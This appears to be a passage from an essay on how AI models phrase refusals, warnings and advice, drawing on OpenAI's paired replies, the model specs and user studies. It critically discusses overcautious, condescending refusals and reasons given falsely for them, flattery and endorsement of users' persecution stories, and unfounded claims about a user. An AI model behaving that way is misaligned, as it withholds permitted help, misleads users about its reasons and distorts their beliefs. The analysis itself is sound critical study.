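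| Altehenger and Menges | A separate question from whether blame makes sense | Blame the assistant if that is likely to improve its replies |
| Altehenger and colleagues | Possibly, if the reply shows poor quality of will | Look for the same fault in its other replies |
| Van der Rijt and colleagues | No, because it can't recognise her demand | Complain to people who can |

Altehenger and colleagues' view is the most favourable to Nadia, but even on that view she has little evidence. The assistant gave her a full answer and offered to say more. It guessed wrongly about her feelings from an eight-word question, and nothing suggests it would have treated another user differently. Habit explains the line at least as well as indifference. Her resentment at the assistant is therefore probably unfitting, though her irritation is easy to understand and a mild complaint to OpenAI would be fair.

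Suppose Nadia had instead calmly replied, "I'm not upset, I'm just curious about the city", and the assistant had told her again that she wasn't broken and refused to discuss the city until she talked about her feelings. It would have disregarded both her account of her state of mind and her clear request. Anyone who thinks a functional attitude can amount to indifference would then have a reasonable case for resentment. Ho and Tollon would still reject that case, because their objection rests on the kind of thing the assistant is, not on the amount of evidence against it.

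## How to word an intervention without passing judgment on the user

OpenAI could change the San Francisco reply without deciding whether anyone had a right to resent it. People who write or train an assistant's replies face the same practical problem. Before choosing the words, they have to decide whether a remark is needed, whether it is about the request or the person, whether the reason given is the real one, whether to say "I" or cite a rule, and whether the user has asked for the remark.

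### Before choosing the words

Suppose the company has dropped its rule against fasting advice, so the assistant may tell Ruth how many days a healthy adult can go without food. The answer alone suits most people who ask. But the company can't tell which few of them are ill, and a warning that most readers skip might stop one of those few from fasting. A warning can only do that if it contains something the reader may not know, such as that fasting is more dangerous for people who take insulin. "Please be careful" gives Ruth no new information and hints that she was going to be careless.

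The line about insulin is about fasting, so the assistant can say it without guessing anything about Ruth, but "I'd be worried about you" involves a guess about her. Yet a general remark is evasive if the user has reported something alarming. If Ruth writes that she is on her fifth day and has fainted twice, the assistant should tell *her* to get medical help. It can still rely only on what she wrote, because fainting twice is a reason to see a doctor whatever her willpower or state of mind.

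Any reason the assistant gives should be true. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals (OpenAI, 2025). That goal is legitimate, but if it explains why Ruth got no answer, expressing worry about her gives her a false reason. If she knew the true reason, she could look the figure up elsewhere or complain about the rule. Companies do have grounds for giving a vague reason or none, because an exact description of a rule can help people get around it and a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong. Those concerns don't justify inventing a kinder reason.

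When an assistant refuses by citing a rule, the user learns that the rule applies to everyone. The first person suits remarks about the conversation itself, such as "I may have misread your question", which would sound absurd as an impersonal notice. It also lets the assistant take some of the blame for a refusal, as people do when they apologise.

Finally, the assistant could ask, "Do you want the medical risks as well?" This leaves the choice with Ruth, but she has to send another message to get them. An offer can also still pass judgment, as "Would you like some support?" does. And the assistant should give some warnings without asking first, such as that two medicines are dangerous together.

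### The paired replies of March 2026

When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant after complaints about its tone, it published old and new answers to the same questions. The two answers to the archery question differ in what the assistant will do as well as in how it talks.

The old model's reason for holding back was that its help could make a weapon more effective. That is a claim about the request, and the archer can dispute it. The model then said it therefore "has to" keep to safe help, which suggests an outside rule without naming one. It told the archer to keep the request within certain forms and asked whether the request was for a game, a story, learning physics or "real archery", adding that it would proceed with "a safe version" either way. The archer had to explain himself, even though no answer could have gotten him the calculation he wanted.

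The new model begins "Yes — I can help with that" and asks for the arrow's mass, the bow's draw weight, the distance and the wind. It also asks whether the scenario is realistic or fictional. This sounds like the old question, but it no longer screens the archer, because the model offers to compute launch angles and arrow drop for a real shot. Removing the restriction removed the suspicion. The new reply still assumes that the archer's purpose is innocent, but most people would want a stranger to assume that about them.

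The San Francisco answers give much the same kind of help as each other, so the differences are mostly in wording.

| GPT-5.2 Instant | View of the user it implies | GPT-5.3 Instant | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "you're not broken, and it's not just you" | Fears being defective | Even "smart, attractive, socially capable people" struggle, usually not because something is "wrong with them" | The same reassurance, moved to the third person |
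| "None of those mean you're unlovable" | Fears being unlovable | "You might not be the problem"; "Not a personal failure" | The assumption that the user blames themselves |
| Perhaps "you're attracting the same emotionally unavailable archetype" | May keep choosing badly | "Based on how you talk about relationships", the user wants depth and respect | A claim to know the user's habits or wishes |
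| "We can diagnose this properly instead of just blaming the city" | Has a condition, and may be making excuses | "Do you feel like the problem is", followed by four possibilities | The request for details, without the diagnosis |

The new model drops the line about being broken, but its first sentence is still a reassurance, so OpenAI's comment that it "jumps straight into the answer" is only partly right. Putting the reassurance in the third person helps, because a reader who never felt defective can take it as a remark about other people. "You might not be the problem" is arguably worse than the wording it replaced, because "might" leaves open the possibility that the user is the problem.

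The strangest remark left in the new reply is its claim about how the user talks about relationships. The published exchange contains only one eight-word question from the user. The new reply also mentions that the user is moving to New York soon, so the model may have had access to earlier conversations that OpenAI didn't publish. If it didn't, the model made the claim up. If it did, the claim has some basis, but it is still more personal than anything the old reply said about the user.

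Both replies contain an answer that doesn't comment on the user's feelings. That answer would begin with the people who expect to leave town, the long hours and the apps, and end by offering to be more specific if the user described what kept going wrong. A user who did feel broken wouldn't be comforted at first, but could mention the feeling in the next message and get comfort that responded to what they had said.

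### Blunt, polite and half-retracted advice

The experiment in *Polite But Boring?* shows how much phrasing alone can change. Its 158 participants imagined being someone who had resolved to behave better and was about to lapse, for example by eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. They told a chatbot their plan, and it tried to correct them in one of three styles:

- *direct*, as in "You should not eat a burger, fries, and coke"
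- *polite*, as in "I respect your choice, but have you considered" a lighter meal
- *verbal leakage*, in which the chatbot let slip its disapproval, hesitated and then rephrased it as a suggestion.

Each participant saw one style in two scenarios, one about their own life and one about a social matter such as voting or saving water. Participants rated the messages on scales from 1 to 7, and the researchers coded the written answers for whether each person would change their plan.

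| Measure | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers describing a change of plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

Even the direct style provoked little anger in absolute terms. The analysis seems to treat each person's two ratings as independent, which overstates its certainty. A cautious check is to count each person once. With the reported standard deviations and group sizes, the difference in anger between direct and polite is then

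$$\frac{2.45 - 1.73}{\sqrt{1.12^2/51 + 0.92^2/55}} \approx 3.6$$

standard errors, well above the usual threshold of about 2. The difference in persuasiveness between direct and verbal leakage comes to only about 1.8, so that finding is less secure.

The polite messages also tended to give a reason, such as health, while the direct ones gave only the instruction. Some of the benefit may come from the reason rather than the courtesy. One person who got the direct style felt that the chatbot "thought I was idiot". Several who got the polite style also called it condescending or patronising, and one said it sounded "like I hadn't thought of that before". Courtesy didn't help them, because they minded being told something obvious, which is a reason to leave the remark out.

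### Asking before advising

*Hey Genie, You Got Me Thinking about My Menu Choices!* (Dubiel, Leiva and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it helps to ask before giving feedback. Thirty people each ordered three meals from a voice assistant called Food Genie, whose recorded lines were chosen by a hidden researcher. During the first meal, the assistant didn't comment on the food. In the unsolicited version, it said after one choice that the dish was high in cholesterol and asked whether the person wanted to reconsider. In the solicited version, it waited until the order was complete, then said that feedback was available and asked whether the person wanted to hear it. If they agreed, it told them that a dish was high in salt.

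On an 11-point scale of appropriateness, people rated the unsolicited feedback 1.00 point lower than no comment, a statistically significant difference. They rated the solicited feedback 0.73 points lower than no comment, which was not significant. The two kinds of feedback didn't differ significantly from each other, so permission didn't clearly make the remark more appropriate. In interviews, though, eleven people preferred the solicited version, nine saw no difference and nobody preferred the unsolicited one.

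Other differences between the conditions make the comparison hard to interpret. The meal without comments always came first, and the two kinds of feedback differed in timing and subject. One participant found the solicited remark *less* appropriate because it came after all the choices, like an afterthought. An earlier conference paper by Dubiel, on an experiment with the same three conditions and also 30 people, reported that unsolicited feedback seemed more appropriate than solicited feedback. Timing could matter as much as permission. The word "solicited" also overstates what people did, since they had agreed to hear a comment they hadn't thought of requesting.

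Eleven of the 30 participants found the feedback patronising and unwelcome, and eight felt judged, although 24 considered it good for their wellbeing. People can evidently find a remark useful and still dislike receiving it.

Neither experiment involved a refusal. Nahar and colleagues studied refusals but varied whether the system explained its refusals, not whether it sounded disapproving. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, found that OpenAI's models tended to follow rules against judgmental refusals better than Anthropic's did, but it didn't measure users' reactions. A more direct test would withhold the same fact from every participant and vary whether the refusal cited a rule, ethics or concern for the user.

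### What the companies' own rules require

The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 lists faults of an overcautious assistant, including moralizing at people who haven't asked for ethical guidance and being condescending about users' ability to handle information or make their own decisions. It also tells Claude to respect users' right to decide matters within their own lives, while caring about their long-term wellbeing.

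Partly to "avoid being paternalistic," OpenAI's 2025 rules placed as many instructions as possible at the lowest level of authority, where a user can override them even implicitly. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a pirate has overridden the default against swearing. By this logic, a user could also switch off an ordinary default caveat. Users cannot change the rules at the highest level, most of which are prohibitions meant to prevent serious harm.

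On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), two of them are human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Neither definition mentions sounding warm. The revision also removed most of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

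That leaves more of the tone to the model. A new part of the Spec covers how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. This could help it make fewer bad guesses, but it also gives the model more material for remarks like "Based on how you talk about relationships". Mowshowitz (2026) found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version was similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the effect on ordinary replies may be small.

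### Courtesy over an unchanged judgment

In the experiment on feedback styles, all three chatbots had the same instruction to correct what the user intended to do, and differed only in manner. One said "I respect your choice" while trying to change that choice. Three times as many answers described giving way to it as to the direct chatbot. The participants had at least imagined making a healthy resolution, so a reminder could serve their own plan. Without such a plan, the same polite wording would make people easier to manage without giving them more say.

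Suppose the assistant still estimates that Joan can't apply the rule about missed tablets, but its makers have trained it to be gracious. It might write, "Great question! Lots of people like to check with their pharmacist, who can give advice that's right for you." The reply isn't insulting, but Joan still doesn't get the rule. This illustrates Turner's objection to the expressive account, because the better wording leaves the assistant's low estimate of Joan unchanged. The new reply also doesn't mention any rules, whereas "Don't worry about the rules" at least showed Joan that there were rules to ask for.

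Evaluators can detect this problem by comparing the facts that different users receive, as the experiments with biographies did, and seeing whether Joan gets the same rule as a surgeon. They won't find it by checking the assistant's tone.

### Flattery and silence

An assistant can also avoid offence by telling people what they want to hear. The newer San Francisco reply does some of this when it claims that dating there is harder for "high-quality people", who are thoughtful and emotionally deep, and credits the user with similar tastes. The user's eight-word message is no better evidence that they are emotionally deep than that they feel broken. Few users would complain about the compliment, so this error is harder for a company to notice.

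Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a more serious version in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They used automated analysis to find exchanges that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that weren't truly their own. The potential for false beliefs was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of the exchanges they describe, the assistant endorsed users' stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, it called a third party "toxic" and told the user what to do about the relationship.

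Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential of this kind got more approval than average. A company that revised its assistant's wording until complaints stopped and ratings rose could therefore end up with flattery. OpenAI has also treated flattery as a fault. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records an October update to make GPT-6 less flattering in ChatGPT, mainly for people on the free and cheapest plans.

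Saying nothing about a mistake can do more harm than flattery. Suppose Joan, the retired pharmacist, writes that she missed yesterday's tablet and will take two tonight. An assistant that has learned not to patronise her might reply that she knows her own medicines best. But the leaflet says never to take two at once, and even experts make mistakes. "Don't take two at once, because the leaflet rules it out" is blunt, but it is about the tablets rather than Joan, and it gives her a fact and a source she can check. An earlier edition of OpenAI's rules, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, left room for this by asking models to help users make their own best decisions and to give critical feedback when appropriate.

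### Whether a notice is more honest than a caring voice

In *Who Cares?*, Branch and Covaci instructed one GPT-5.2 assistant to be warm and another to be neutral and procedural, then gave both the same three messages. They didn't test the replies on users, but their comparison gives arguments for each style.

The case for the notice is clearest in Branch and Covaci's example of a rejected application. The warm assistant writes, "I'm sorry you're dealing with that", while the neutral one asks for the text of the decision and offers to extract the reason, the deadline and the options for appeal. If a public authority runs the assistant, the warm version seems to be on the applicant's side while representing the body that rejected them. Branch and Covaci suggest that being open about whom the assistant represents may itself be a form of care. The same reasoning applies to Ruth's refusal if a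 company rule caused it. Some of Food Genie's customers also liked that it was impersonal. Twelve preferred to hear the feedback from a machine and four from a person, and one thought the same remark from a waiter would have been more offensive.

The case for the caring voice is strongest when someone is in danger. In another example, a user who hasn't slept for days writes that everyone would be better off without them, and asks the assistant to stay and tell them what to do. The neutral assistant begins, "Your message indicates acute distress and possible risk of self-harm." This judges the person as much as the warm reply does, and it reads like a case file. The warm assistant says it is glad the user spoke up and offers to help write to someone they trust, which may keep them talking. But it also promises, "I can stay with you in this conversation", and the user may later expect a continuity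 the system can't provide. Branch and Covaci suggest a brief acknowledgement followed by prominent steps towards human help, without language that implies companionship beyond the exchange.

An impersonal notice can also be dishonest. Suppose a filter labels Ruth vulnerable because of something she wrote last month, and she then reads, "This service does not provide guidance on extended fasting." Other users still get this guidance, so the notice misrepresents a decision about her as a rule for everyone. The assistant could instead say, "I've held back because you told me you skip dinner after bad days." That would be more intrusive and quite possibly more annoying, but it would be true, and Ruth could reply that she only skipped dinner during one bad week in March.
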